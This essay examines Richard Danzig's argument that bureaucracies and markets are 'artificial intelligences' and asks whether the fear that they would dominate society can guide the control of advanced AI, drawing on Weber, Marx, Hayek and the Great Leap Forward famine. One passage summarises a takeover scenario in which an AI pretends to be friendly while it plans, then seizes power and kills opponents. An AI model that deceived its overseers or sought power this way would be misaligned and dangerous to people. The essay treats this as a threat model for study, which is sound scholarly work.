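# Bureaucracies and markets as precedents for controlling advanced AI

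## In what sense are bureaucracies and markets artificial intelligences?

Bureaucracies and markets are the two main ways large societies make decisions that no single person could make, such as who qualifies for a pension or what a tonne of wheat costs. A bureaucracy is a public or private organisation, such as a tax authority or an insurer's claims department, that makes decisions using written rules, fixed roles, a chain of command and records. A market is a system in which many buyers and sellers, each acting for themselves, produce prices that guide what people make and who gets it. For about two centuries, critics of each have feared that it would escape the control of the society that built it. People now have much the same fear about artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data, and some writers have asked whether experience with bureaucracies and markets can guide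 efforts to control AI.

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig argues that all three are "artificial intelligences" because they are inventions for handling more information than a human mind can. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with most of the funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The term ordinarily means only the software, which Danzig calls "machine intelligence". He uses it more broadly because people usually compare AI with an individual human mind. He thinks this makes AI look stranger than it is, since people have long complained that bureaucracies and markets are opaque, rigid and fixated on a few variables.

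### A loose definition of intelligence

Danzig concedes that intelligence has no precise definition. He treats it as a label people attach to anything that takes in information, processes it in a way observers cannot fully follow, and returns a decision or other output worth more than what went in. An office that turns forms into a pension award, a commodity exchange and a program that recognises faces all fit this description. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, reaches a similar position from the study of artificial life. Since there is no agreed definition, he proposes comparing how brains, swarms and computers organise information instead of asking whether each is really intelligent.

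This definition is loose enough to include much else. Danzig acknowledges in his endnotes that legislatures might qualify, and that other people may want to add an ability to learn or to act autonomously. He thinks bureaucracies and markets meet those conditions too, though they learn much more slowly than machines. He also argues that their human members don't make them less artificial, just as a shoemaker doesn't make shoes natural. He jokingly asks whether shoes that improve with wear have "learned" as well, which shows how little the label settles. The comparison depends on two more specific properties that he attributes to bureaucracies, markets and AI alike. They work from very narrow inputs, and they find patterns in those inputs without understanding causes.

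### Narrow inputs

A bureaucracy takes in entries on forms, a market takes in bids and offers, and a computer takes in bits. Information that doesn't fit the format is lost. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call this "coarse-graining", a term from complexity science for summarizing something complex by keeping some of the information and discarding the rest.

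Their best example is the grading of wheat in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders building a national market sorted wheat into a small number of grades, so that buyers could tell good grain from bad without inspecting it. Each grade covered a range of quality, and the owners of the grain elevators (the large storehouses that bought from farmers) learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to move all of it into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble organising against a scheme that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain.

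The grade was useful because it discarded information, and the elevator owners made money from the information it discarded. Other coarse-grainings are useful for the same reason and can be exploited in the same way. Standard surnames, land registers and census categories do for a state roughly what grades did for the grain trade, and James C. Scott calls the result "legibility". Friedrich Hayek's defence of markets depends on how much a price can leave out. In an AI system, the coarse-graining is partly internal. During training, the model builds its own compressed representations of the data, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that some of these may not correspond to any human concept.

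### Patterns without causes

Danzig says the three systems also all rely on correlation. Someone who knows only that rain usually follows a falling barometer can make good forecasts without knowing what connects the two. Danzig calls knowledge of the connection "conceptual" and thinks it belongs to people.

Markets are Danzig's purest example. A price for wheat emerges from many offers, and nothing in the mechanism represents why wheat is scarce. The same mechanism sets wages and the prices of Rembrandts. Danzig borrows the economist Charles Lindblom's description of markets as "mindless and purposeless". He argues that low-level officials work in a comparable way, matching a case to a rule without asking whether the rule makes sense, and he later uses this similarity to give advice on supervising AI. His example for machines is deep learning, in which a layered network of simple units adjusts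 itself, example by example, until its errors shrink. Deep-learning programs learned to translate by correlating the English, French and German versions of European Union documents, and their programmers did not need to speak the languages.

Because each system combines so many inputs, no single participant has its results in their head. *Social Media as Windows on the Social Life of the Mind* (2007) describes market economies and bureaucracies as carrying out computations that "cannot be localized" to the mind of any member. Danzig thinks this is much of what people mean when they call something intelligent, since a process that everyone can follow strikes them as mere calculation. He adds that nobody would need a market if anyone could predict it.

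The account fits market prices but not traders, who have plenty of theories about why wheat is scarce and trade on them. It fits bureaucracies less well. Danzig himself limits the claim to their lower levels and says that supervisors add conceptual thought. Even this limited claim may be too strong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI and the administrative state, describes officials as identifying possible responses to a problem and modelling the consequences of each. This is causal reasoning, even if they do it with poor information and settle for a good-enough answer. Farrell and Shalizi, following the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, add that officials at every level weigh goals that share no common scale. In the Second World War, for example, staff at the US War Production Board had to trade military needs against civilian ones without a rule for doing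 so. On this view, the forms restrict what officials think about but don't stop them from thinking. Bureaucracies therefore resemble deep learning strongly in their narrow inputs, but rather weakly in their use of patterns without causes.

Danzig also describes how bureaucracies and markets differ. Bureaucracies try to exclude personal judgement and anything that is not in the record, whereas markets take in rumour, taste and self-interested guesswork, because their purpose is to draw out what individuals believe. Commodity prices, for example, rightly respond to the weather within hours, but an official who changed her decisions because of the weather would be guilty of misconduct.

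### Command, seduction and scavenging

All of this processing needs data, and Danzig thinks the three systems differ most in how they get it. He writes that "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge."

A state bureaucracy can order people to register a birth or file a tax return, and punish those who don't. A market has no such power, but it gives people a financial incentive to find things out and to disclose them through their offers to buy or sell. For example, a farmer who hears of a failed harvest elsewhere and holds out for more money reveals some of that news through the asking price. Developers of AI could neither compel nor reward people on that scale, so for most of the field's history they gathered data that others had produced for other purposes, such as the European Union's translations, or generated artificial data by simulation. Simulated data helps with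 training and testing, but Danzig held that analysing anything as complicated as human behaviour would need real data for some time.

AI therefore depended on bureaucracies and markets for its data, which they did not always supply readily. Danzig cites a former head of data operations at Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, who reported that his team lost months waiting for other offices to release data, which they treated "like currency". But Danzig did not expect the dependence to last. Phones, vehicles, cameras and thermostats produce records without any official or trader asking for them, and simulated worlds are getting richer. He predicted that this would increase "the independent power of machines and those who control them". This prediction qualifies his argument that data limits an AI system, because it implies that the limit loosens over time.

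### What has changed since January 2022

Danzig published ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and parts of his account of deep learning are now out of date. He wrote that only humans had insight into causes and that machines posed no challenge to the human monopoly on conceptual thinking. Language models now explain mechanisms, trace a fault in a program to its source and suggest experiments that would distinguish between two hypotheses. Whether this amounts to understanding is still disputed. Farrell and Shalizi regard the models as very good statistical summaries of human writing, whose output only loosely approximates reasoning. But we can no longer infer from the systems' behavior that they lack causal thought, as Danzig could. He allowed for this possibility in an endnote, where he wrote that machines were already producing working code and fairly convincing poetry, and that the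 line between correlating and grasping causes "may turn out to be illusory".

His statement that intelligent machines have no independent power to command or seduce is also out of date. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on agents and market forces, describes agents as a new type of market participant that can respond in milliseconds and share what they have learned with one another through software. An agent with a budget could buy information or ask for it, rather than rely on what others have already made available.

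The account of narrow inputs has held up better. Users can now write to a model in ordinary language instead of filling in fields, but training still compresses an enormous body of data into a summary, and that summary still serves some people badly. Farrell and Shalizi explain that fitting a model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations, including those of small groups whom the training data barely covers. The model's output may give no sign that a case is one of these.

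### The claim about superintelligence

The argument so far concerns existing systems. Danzig extends it to future ones in a short separate comment, where he makes the claim that matters most for controlling advanced AI. He argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to shape the debate. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Bostrom argued that if people built one, the fate of humankind would depend on its actions, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

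Bostrom imagined a machine powerful enough to "assert itself against the ... world", as Danzig quotes him, with some words cut. Danzig replies that people have long regarded bureaucracies and markets as forces of exactly this kind. Experience shows, he says, that the power of both has been "proportionate to their capacities for gathering data" and also to their "vulnerability to data limitations and distortions". He thinks the same is likely to hold for any superintelligence. (Taken literally, the sentence has power growing with vulnerability. He plainly means that power rises with the ability to gather data and falls where the data is missing or false.)

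Danzig argues that intelligence is not omniscience, and that a system that simulates the world has to check its simulation against the real one. Even a machine in command of weapons would need to know what they can do and where to aim them. Day-to-day control over people also works less by force than by rewards and punishments, and whoever hands these out needs to know a lot about the people concerned. In an endnote, he adds limits unrelated to data, including that some problems require impossible amounts of computation and that people tend to change once someone has understood them. He says the computer scientist Stuart Russell accepts such limits but thinks they make little practical difference.

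This is a claim about likelihood, and it leaves open how much a system could know. A system could know far less than everything and still know enough to do great damage. The comment also appeals to experience but documents no case in which bad data held back a bureaucracy or a market.

### Three meanings of "asserting itself"

Another difficulty is that Bostrom's phrase is ambiguous. A system asserts itself against society, roughly, when it pursues its own survival, growth or targets at the expense of the people it was meant to serve, in a way they cannot readily reverse. At least three different situations fit that description, and Danzig does not distinguish between them in his comment.

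One is rule by the people in charge of the system. The Chicago elevator owners profited from the grading scheme because the grain passed through their elevators. Saying that "the market" exploited the farmers would hide who did it. A dictator with an efficient secret police is another example, as would be a small group that controlled a very capable AI.

Another is unintended harm from rules. Suppose a disability office rejects a claimant because her condition comes and goes and the form has no box for that. No official wanted this, and perhaps none could have prevented it. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) similarly describes many companies as too complex for any one manager to control, and the network of people that steers them as optimising profit with no more regard for morality than a chatbot has.

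Bostrom had in mind a different kind of system, one that acts on its own goals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, describes how such a system might take over. Researchers build an AI that becomes useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and rapidly becomes more capable. It makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, then carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

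Writers disagree about whether bureaucracies and markets pursue goals. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, says that corporations have goals and decide how to reach them, which makes them intelligent agents by the standard textbook definition. He considers them a more pressing concern than a robot takeover, a risk he believes is very small. By contrast, Farrell and Shalizi argue that bureaucracies and markets, like present-day AI, have nothing one could reasonably call intention, and that people merely have an old habit of talking as if they did. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that takes Bostrom's kind of worry seriously, notes in passing that the most powerful human actors have always been groups, such as countries and corporations. That gives some support to treating organisations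 as a precedent, though a human group can include members who refuse to go along.

The distinction matters because data has different effects in each situation. When the danger comes from the people in charge, their ignorance protects everyone else, because officials cannot tax or conscript a man they cannot find. When the danger comes from rules that misfire, ignorance causes the harm, and the claimant would have been better off if the office had known more about her. Danzig's argument applies as he intended to a machine with its own goals, since a plan based on false information tends to fail. But such a machine would also have a reason to seek the information it lacked, and the abilities Bostrom ascribes to it include hacking, manipulating people and developing new means of surveillance.

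## Who feared that bureaucracies and markets would dominate society?

The fear that Danzig invokes against Bostrom is old. Some writers who held it blamed rulers or officials, while others blamed a process that nobody directs. Writers in a rival tradition welcomed markets as protection against the state.

### Hobbes's artificial man

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, just as the English civil wars were ending. In its introduction he asks why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having an artificial life. He describes the state as an "artificial man" that people make for their own protection, bigger and stronger than a natural one. The magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move every limb to do its duty. Hobbes was recommending that people make this artificial man, and he likened the founding of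 a state to God's creation of man, though Danzig cites the phrase as a sign that people once felt the state was unnatural.

Hobbes saw why people might fear the sovereign they had made. *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, a later chapter of the book, explains why they cannot take the power back. Subjects agree with one another to obey a sovereign, who promises them nothing in return and so cannot break the agreement. If some of them claim he has broken it, there is no judge above both sides to settle the dispute. The sovereign also commands the army, appoints the judges and decides which doctrines people may teach.

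Hobbes considers the objection that people living under such unlimited power must be miserable. He answers that no government does as much harm as a civil war, and that a ruler gains nothing by weakening his subjects because his own strength depends on theirs. The second answer holds only while the ruler needs his subjects to work and fight.

### Weber on officials and their masters

Unlike Hobbes, the German sociologist Max Weber did not take it for granted that officials would do what the sovereign wanted. Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1921) gave the description that most later writers have in mind, and stressed that a bureaucracy's staff are trained and work full-time. He thought bureaucracy was faster and more precise than older kinds of administration, much as a machine is compared with handwork, and often cheaper than the unpaid service of local notables. He therefore expected it to spread,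 and thought that once established it was among the social structures "hardest to destroy".

Part of his explanation is that each official performs a small, specialised task, depends on the job for a living, and can neither start the apparatus nor stop it. Officials all have an interest in keeping it going, and an office tends to survive after it has done what its founders wanted. The public comes to depend on services that nobody outside the bureaucracy has the training to provide, so an interruption brings chaos. Weber thought the followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to believe that they could end domination by destroying public records. Officials and citizens would still have the habit of following the rules, and a new government could appeal to that habit to get the apparatus running again.

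The officials also know more than the people they serve. Weber says their nominal master, whether a king, a parliament or the whole electorate, is a "dilettante facing the expert". When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Secrecy widens this gap in knowledge. Diplomats and generals have real reasons for it, but Weber thought officials kept far more secret than their work required, and that they preferred a badly informed parliament because it was weak. This complicates Danzig's claim about data, because missing information limits the power of a bureaucracy's supervisors as well as the bureaucracy's power over the public.

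Weber did not conclude that officials always win, and he left open whether their power was growing. The impersonal routine that makes a bureaucracy hard to abolish also makes it easy to capture, since an occupying army can keep the existing officials at work and replace only those at the top. After Bismarck resigned, he found that the ministers he had trained to depend on him carried on as if nothing much had happened. A monarch could also dismiss a troublesome official more easily than a feudal ruler could remove a vassal, because ambitious juniors were always waiting for promotion. Weber also argued that being indispensable does not by itself give officials power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies.

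Later critics of bureaucracy have often been less careful. In *Bureaucracy*, Kamenka (1989) separates describing bureaucracies from making claims about their effects. He says these claims may be true even if they are often "grossly exaggerated".

### Michels and the party that became its own purpose

Robert Michels, a younger friend of Weber's, asked whether an organisation could avoid this if its members were committed to equality. His test case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party to reach a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, Michels begins by conceding that democracy is impossible without organisation. Workers have to organise to press a claim, so they cannot escape the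 problem by refusing to.

The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* explains that hundreds of thousands of members cannot run a large party from day to day, so they need full-time leaders who know the business. The members formally control these leaders through conferences of delegates, but in practice the leaders come to treat the party as an end in itself, although its founders meant it as a means to revolution. Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy".

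Jacobin disputes much of his theory but grants that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. The motive it gives is that workers who become paid politicians usually stop living like workers and hold comfortable positions that they would lose if the party collapsed. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examines an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. This suggests that staff control is a strong tendency rather than a law, and that an organised opposition can check it.

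### Marx and Polanyi on markets

Weber's officials and Michels's party leaders benefit from their position, but in Karl Marx's account of markets, even the people at the top are under compulsion. He argues in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that competition forces each capitalist to keep expanding and to hold down costs, whatever he would prefer, and he calls the capitalist one of the wheels in a social mechanism. A manufacturer who shortens the working day while his rivals do not has higher costs, loses sales and may lose the business.

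He gives an example from the Staffordshire potteries. In 1863 twenty-six firms there, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's work. They said they deplored the practice, but that competition from other firms made it impossible for manufacturers to end it by agreement. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year. The owners profited from the children's work, but none of them could have ended the practice alone. The market was enough to cause the harm, without any machine that had goals of its own, because it drove out firms that behaved better than their rivals.

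Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, was more concerned with markets. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he called labour, land and money "fictitious commodities", because markets treat them as goods although nobody produces them for sale. Labour is people's lives, and land is their natural surroundings. When a wheat surplus lowers the price, farmers can plant less, but a surplus of labour consists of people, who still have to eat. A sudden shortage of money can ruin sound businesses much as a drought ruins sound farms. Polanyi thought that a society which left all three entirely to the market would destroy itself, but also that societies react by protecting themselves.

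Polanyi insisted that officials built this market system, which other critics treat as a runaway force. He dated England's competitive labour market to 1834, when Parliament cut back relief for poor people who were able to work, and he stressed how much administration it took to create free markets and keep them open. Danzig borrows a longer history from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, in which turning land, labour and capital into things for sale was an "agonized convulsion" that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth.

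### Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), connected these older fears with the computer. Near the end of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argues that an organisation which uses people only as cogs and levers is a machine, and that it makes little difference what its parts are made of. He called government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood".

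Wiener's main worry was that either kind of machine would give people what they asked for when they had asked for the wrong thing. He illustrated this with a story by W. W. Jacobs about a couple who wish on a magic monkey's paw for £200. They receive it the next day, as compensation for the death of their son in a factory accident. AI researchers now discuss the same difficulty as a problem of alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves want it to.

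In a review of Wiener's earlier work, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle imagined a machine that governed whole populations. Wiener replied that such machines were helpless by themselves, and that the real danger was a small group of people using them to increase its control over everyone else. His position is therefore closer to Weber's remarks on how easily new rulers can take over a bureaucracy than to Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine itself seizes power.

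### Those who feared the ruler more

Many earlier thinkers had seen markets as a remedy for domination. The economist Albert Hirschman recovered their arguments in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). Montesquieu, writing in 1748, gave much of the credit to the bill of exchange, a written order for payment that merchants could send abroad. A king could confiscate land or gold, but he could hardly find wealth that existed as paper in several countries, and if he tried to seize it, the merchants would move it elsewhere. Rulers therefore had to govern more moderately. This is an early version of Danzig's claim about data, because the king's power was limited by what he knew of his subjects' wealth.

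The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart added a different reason. He compared a modern economy to a watch so delicate that a rough hand would break it, and he thought this would make even a despot careful. Hirschman doubted that events had borne out such hopes. He pointed out that Adam Ferguson and Alexis de Tocqueville had already seen how a government could use the same argument against its citizens. A ruler can say that strikers and protesters must not disturb such a fragile economy either, and citizens absorbed in private business may well agree.

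Friedrich Hayek feared central planners. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) argues that a government cannot plan a whole economy unless people agree in detail on what the economy is for, which free people never do. Without that agreement, legislators leave the decisions to experts, who impose their own ranking of everyone's needs. Since people need economic means for almost everything they want to do, whoever controls those means largely decides which wants are met. Hayek thought a rich employer had much less power than a planner, because a worker could leave for another employer.

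Hayek accepted that nobody controlled the market. He argued that people in a complex society must submit either to the market's impersonal forces or to the arbitrary power of other people, and that the market was safer. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, points out that Hayek even celebrated markets' inability to be just. So Hayek and Marx agree that nobody controls the market, but disagree about whether this protects people. Being able to change employers protects a worker from one bad employer, but it helps less when competition drives all employers to offer the same terms.

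### Corporations as "slow AIs"

The comparison returned when programmers began to worry about superintelligence. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Leipzig in 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross said that society already had experience of runaway AI in the form of corporations, which he called "slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) summarised the idea as a machine that people designed to optimise for one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Stross thought technology billionaires feared AI so much because they were projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command.

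*Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) takes its title from a thought experiment that Stross used, in which an AI with the single goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the analogy, profit is the corporation's single goal. This adds a purpose that Marx's explanation does not need. Wedgwood's firm also asked for a law that would restrain it, which no paperclip maximiser would do. Another objection is that corporations are not superintelligent. Stross concedes a good deal by calling them "slow", since the potters had time to petition and Parliament had time to act.

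Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, went further in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays written in response to Wiener's book. He counted nation-states as well as corporations as hybrid superintelligences made of people and information technology. He said their goals emerge from how the whole system works and do not always match the interests of the people who created them. Michels had made the same observation about the German party without the computing terms, though he could identify whose interests had taken over.

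In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman draws on Hobbes to describe states and corporations as robots that people began building several centuries ago. They can do things that no individual can, and they need never die. Runciman argues that people have already been through something like the "Singularity", programmers' term for a future time when machines will exceed human intelligence and escape human control. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a review of the book, suggests that AI may teach people about states and corporations, rather than the reverse. Runciman's account improves on the paperclip analogy because it can treat a state as an agent that makes war and owes money without giving it a single obsessive goal. It also again raises Weber's question of who really makes the decisions inside these organizations.

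### Shoggoths

Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, accept the resemblance but draw a calmer conclusion. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in a 1931 novel by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, one of a race of artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. People in the technology industry had adopted it as an image of language models, which they pictured as something vast and alien behind a smiling mask. In his longer version of the essay, Farrell says that markets, bureaucracies and even democracy are shoggoths too. Each condenses more human knowledge than any one mind could hold, and each can seem friendly but looks monstrous to someone who has just lost a job to economic change or become stuck in an official procedure. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) combines this image with Stross's and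 calls all three "slow-AI" systems.

The argument goes back to a 2012 piece by Shalizi, which placed the true Singularity in the industrial revolution. In a passage Farrell quotes, Shalizi says that the market and bureaucracy had no human-like purpose but did have "an implacable drive" to expand and to draw in more and more of the world. Marx and Weber show how a system can have such a drive without a purpose. Firms that grow tend to survive and firms that do not tend to fail, so the market spreads without having that as a goal. Governments adopt bureaucracy because it outperforms the alternatives, and its staff then have reasons to keep it.

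Farrell and Shalizi see language models as new and much smaller members of this family. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* later restated the view, grouping the models with markets and state bureaucracies as systems that reorganise information so that people can coordinate on a large scale. Farrell infers that machine-learning systems will not rise up against people "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. How reassuring this is depends on what one thinks those systems did. The inference also fits a model that condenses human writing better than it fits an AI agent set to pursue a goal.

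### Did the complaints fade because the danger was small?

Danzig is reassured by how people got used to bureaucracies and markets. He says both seemed artificial and dehumanising when they were new, but hardly anyone now calls them unnatural, even though people still criticise what they do. He quotes a remark that bureaucracy has become "the water in which we swim", and the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that whatever exists when you are born is normal while anything invented after you turn thirty-five is against the natural order. He expects the next few years to be hard, because AI is spreading faster than bureaucracies or markets did, but he thinks people will come to accept it once it is part of ordinary institutions.

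This argument is persuasive within limits, and Danzig makes only modest claims for it. He regards opacity as a more lasting concern than artificiality, and he expects failures of AI to bring demands for regulation, as failures of markets and bureaucracies did. But his argument offers little reassurance about domination, which most of the writers above did not attribute to novelty. Frederick's officials could ignore him because they knew more than he did. The pottery owners employed children because their competitors did. Neither mechanism weakens as people get used to it, and Weber thought habit helped keep officials in power.

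Complaints can fade because a law removed the worst of the harm, as the Factory Acts did for some children. They can also fade because nobody alive remembers life without the system, or because people see no way of managing without it, and in those cases the system is no safer than before. In some places people had good reason to keep quiet. Farrell, following James Scott, says that bureaucratic planning could do horrific harm to people where leaders answered to few voters or none, and those were also the places where complaining was most dangerous.

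Danzig lists electric light, the birth control pill, the automobile and nuclear weapons among the things people have come to accept through familiarity. Road accidents still kill more than a million people a year, and a nuclear war could kill far more than that in a day.

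## How do records give a bureaucracy power, and false reports limit it?

Danzig claims that records give a bureaucracy power and that missing or false records limit that power. For the first claim, Danzig relies on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the American political scientist James C. Scott. Scott calls a society legible to the extent that officials have recorded its people and land in standard forms that a distant office can read. Economists and historians have provided evidence on the second claim by studying several episodes in which officials sent false reports to their superiors. In the worst episode, the false reports contributed to a famine that killed at least 16 million people.

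### Surnames, land registers and standard measures

In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, complained that most people there had no fixed family name, which made it hard to run courts, collect taxes or keep order. His government drew up a catalogue of surnames and sent pages of it to the towns, where local officials gave each family a name. Before this, an official looking for a particular Juan had to ask the neighbours which Juan was meant, and they could claim not to know. Once the same surname appeared in the parish, tax and court registers, an official could trace one man through all of them without anyone's help.

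Land registers did something similar for property. In many European villages, one family sowed a field, others had the right to graze animals on its stubble, and the poor could gather the fallen grain. Officials could not tax such an arrangement from a distance, so the state usually demanded a lump sum from the village and let local notables decide who paid what. A cadastral map, which shows every plot's boundaries and owner, let the state bill each owner directly. Courts then enforced the map, and people could lose grazing rights that it left out.

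Standard measures let a government compare one place with another. Scott notes that a pint was a little under a litre in eighteenth-century Paris but more than three litres in one Burgundian town. Bushels varied as much, so a minister who received grain figures in local units could not tell which province was short of food. The metric system, which the French revolutionaries introduced in the 1790s, made the figures comparable. A government could use them to send grain where people were hungry, or to find grain it could take.

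All three reforms made the state less dependent on local people's knowledge, but did not end that dependence, because someone still had to fill in the register.

### What gets lost on the way up

A minister seldom sees the register itself, only a summary of summaries. In the 1960s, the economists Gordon Tullock and Oliver Williamson worked out how information is lost this way. If each layer of an organisation passes on a share *a* of what matters in the reports it receives, the share that reaches the top after *n* layers is *aⁿ*. With six layers that each pass on 90%, about 53% reaches the top. At 95% per layer, about a quarter is still lost.

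Orders passed down lose content in the same way. If a minister hears of a village's problem through six layers and sends a correction back through the same six, about 28% of the content survives the round trip.

Williamson used this reasoning to explain why firms do not grow indefinitely. If every manager supervises ten people, six layers connect the head of an organisation to a million workers. If every manager supervises a hundred, three layers are enough, and 73% of the information survives if *a* stays the same. But a manager who has to read a hundred reports will probably understand each one less well, which lowers *a*.

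The model is crude. Nobody can easily measure *a* in a real ministry, and it surely varies between layers. Leaving out information is also part of a manager's job, since a minister who received every village's ledger would learn very little from them. The omissions do harm only when they include something he needed to know. Honest mistakes also partly cancel out, because one county's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

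Officials in the same position usually have reason to lie in the same direction, so their lies do not cancel out in this way. If each of six layers exaggerates the figure it receives by 12%, the figure at the top is almost twice the true one (1.12⁶ is about 1.97).

### Why officials misreport

The economist Canice Prendergast gave one explanation in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A boss who cannot check a report directly tends to judge it by whether it agrees with what he already thinks. His subordinates therefore do better by guessing his opinion than by telling him theirs, and he learns less than they know. In Prendergast's model the boss understands this and discounts what he hears, so he is badly informed but not consistently misled. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016), a preliminary study of the Chinese famine, Fan, Xiong and Zhou argue that real bosses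 may not discount enough, especially when the reports say what they hope to hear. They suggest, as an anecdote, that something similar happened at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive dismissed two dissenting risk managers before it failed in 2008.

Soviet factory managers had reasons to understate their factories' capacity to their superiors and to overstate their output. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with émigrés, found that managers understated what their factories could produce while planners were setting targets. A factory that easily beat its target was likely to be given a higher one the next year. Once the target was set, bonuses depended on meeting it, so a manager who had fallen short was tempted to report goods that did not exist.

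Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied this kind of accounting fraud between 1943 and 1962. He concludes that it was apparently widespread in some branches of the economy at some periods, and that it commonly involved a conspiracy. A manager who reports imaginary output needs a bookkeeper who will sign for it and perhaps a customer who will not complain, so requiring a second signature offers little protection. The authorities punished some offenders and were lenient with others, depending partly on political and social factors. Harrison's evidence cannot settle how far Soviet output figures were wrong overall, because undetected fraud left no cases to study.

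A number can also be misleading when nobody has lied. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an inspector could count from the street, on the reasonable assumption that bigger houses had more of them. Scott says that peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which affected their health for more than a century. The inspectors counted correctly, but the count became a worse measure of a house's size.

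Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply the law to any proxy, a number that stands in for the real goal. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi mention Netflix researchers who wanted to train systems to produce good art and measured quality by hours of viewer engagement. Viewers may spend many hours on something they do not think is good.

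### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. It took nearly 30% of the harvest to feed the cities, supply provinces short of grain, pay for imported machinery and resell to villages that could not feed themselves. In 1958 millions of peasants left farming for industry, and those who remained worked in communes, where they were no longer rewarded for individual effort.

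Mao denounced colleagues who urged caution and promoted those who supported him. Local officials began competing to report record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September a rice field in Guangdong had supposedly produced about 450 tonnes a hectare, though even ten would be excellent today. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 output to the central government, Jilin by 13% and Shandong by 308%. Half of them reported more than double what they had grown.

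The leaders did not believe all of this. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Tan knew that officials were lying but could not find out how much.

Expecting a surplus, the Chinese government cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959. It exported 4.16 million tons of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The harvest fell by 15%, yet the state took more grain than the year before. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the deaths that followed between 1959 and 1961, ranging from 16.5 million (the demographer Ansley Coale) through 30 million (Judith Banister) to 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter).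 The political scientist Jeremy Wallace, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, traces more than 30 million deaths to exaggerated provincial statistics that led the central government to take the crops.

To infer whether the central and provincial governments knew that people were starving, Fan and colleagues looked at what each did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. If both knew about a famine and wanted to relieve it, the centre should have taken less from the worst-hit provinces, and those provinces should have sold more back.

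The study covers 1954 to 1966 and adjusts for population, urbanisation, rainfall and other differences between provinces. The table gives the estimates for every 100 tons that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain that the centre took out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
| 1956 (floods) | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
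| 1959 (famine) | no clear change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 (famine) | no clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 (relief begins) | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

The centre responded to harvest failures after the floods of 1954 and 1956, but not again until 1961. The provinces responded in 1959. When Fan and colleagues measured the famine by deaths rather than harvests, they found that the centre took more grain from the worst-hit provinces in 1959. That result is weaker evidence of the centre's ignorance, because taking more grain would itself have caused more deaths.

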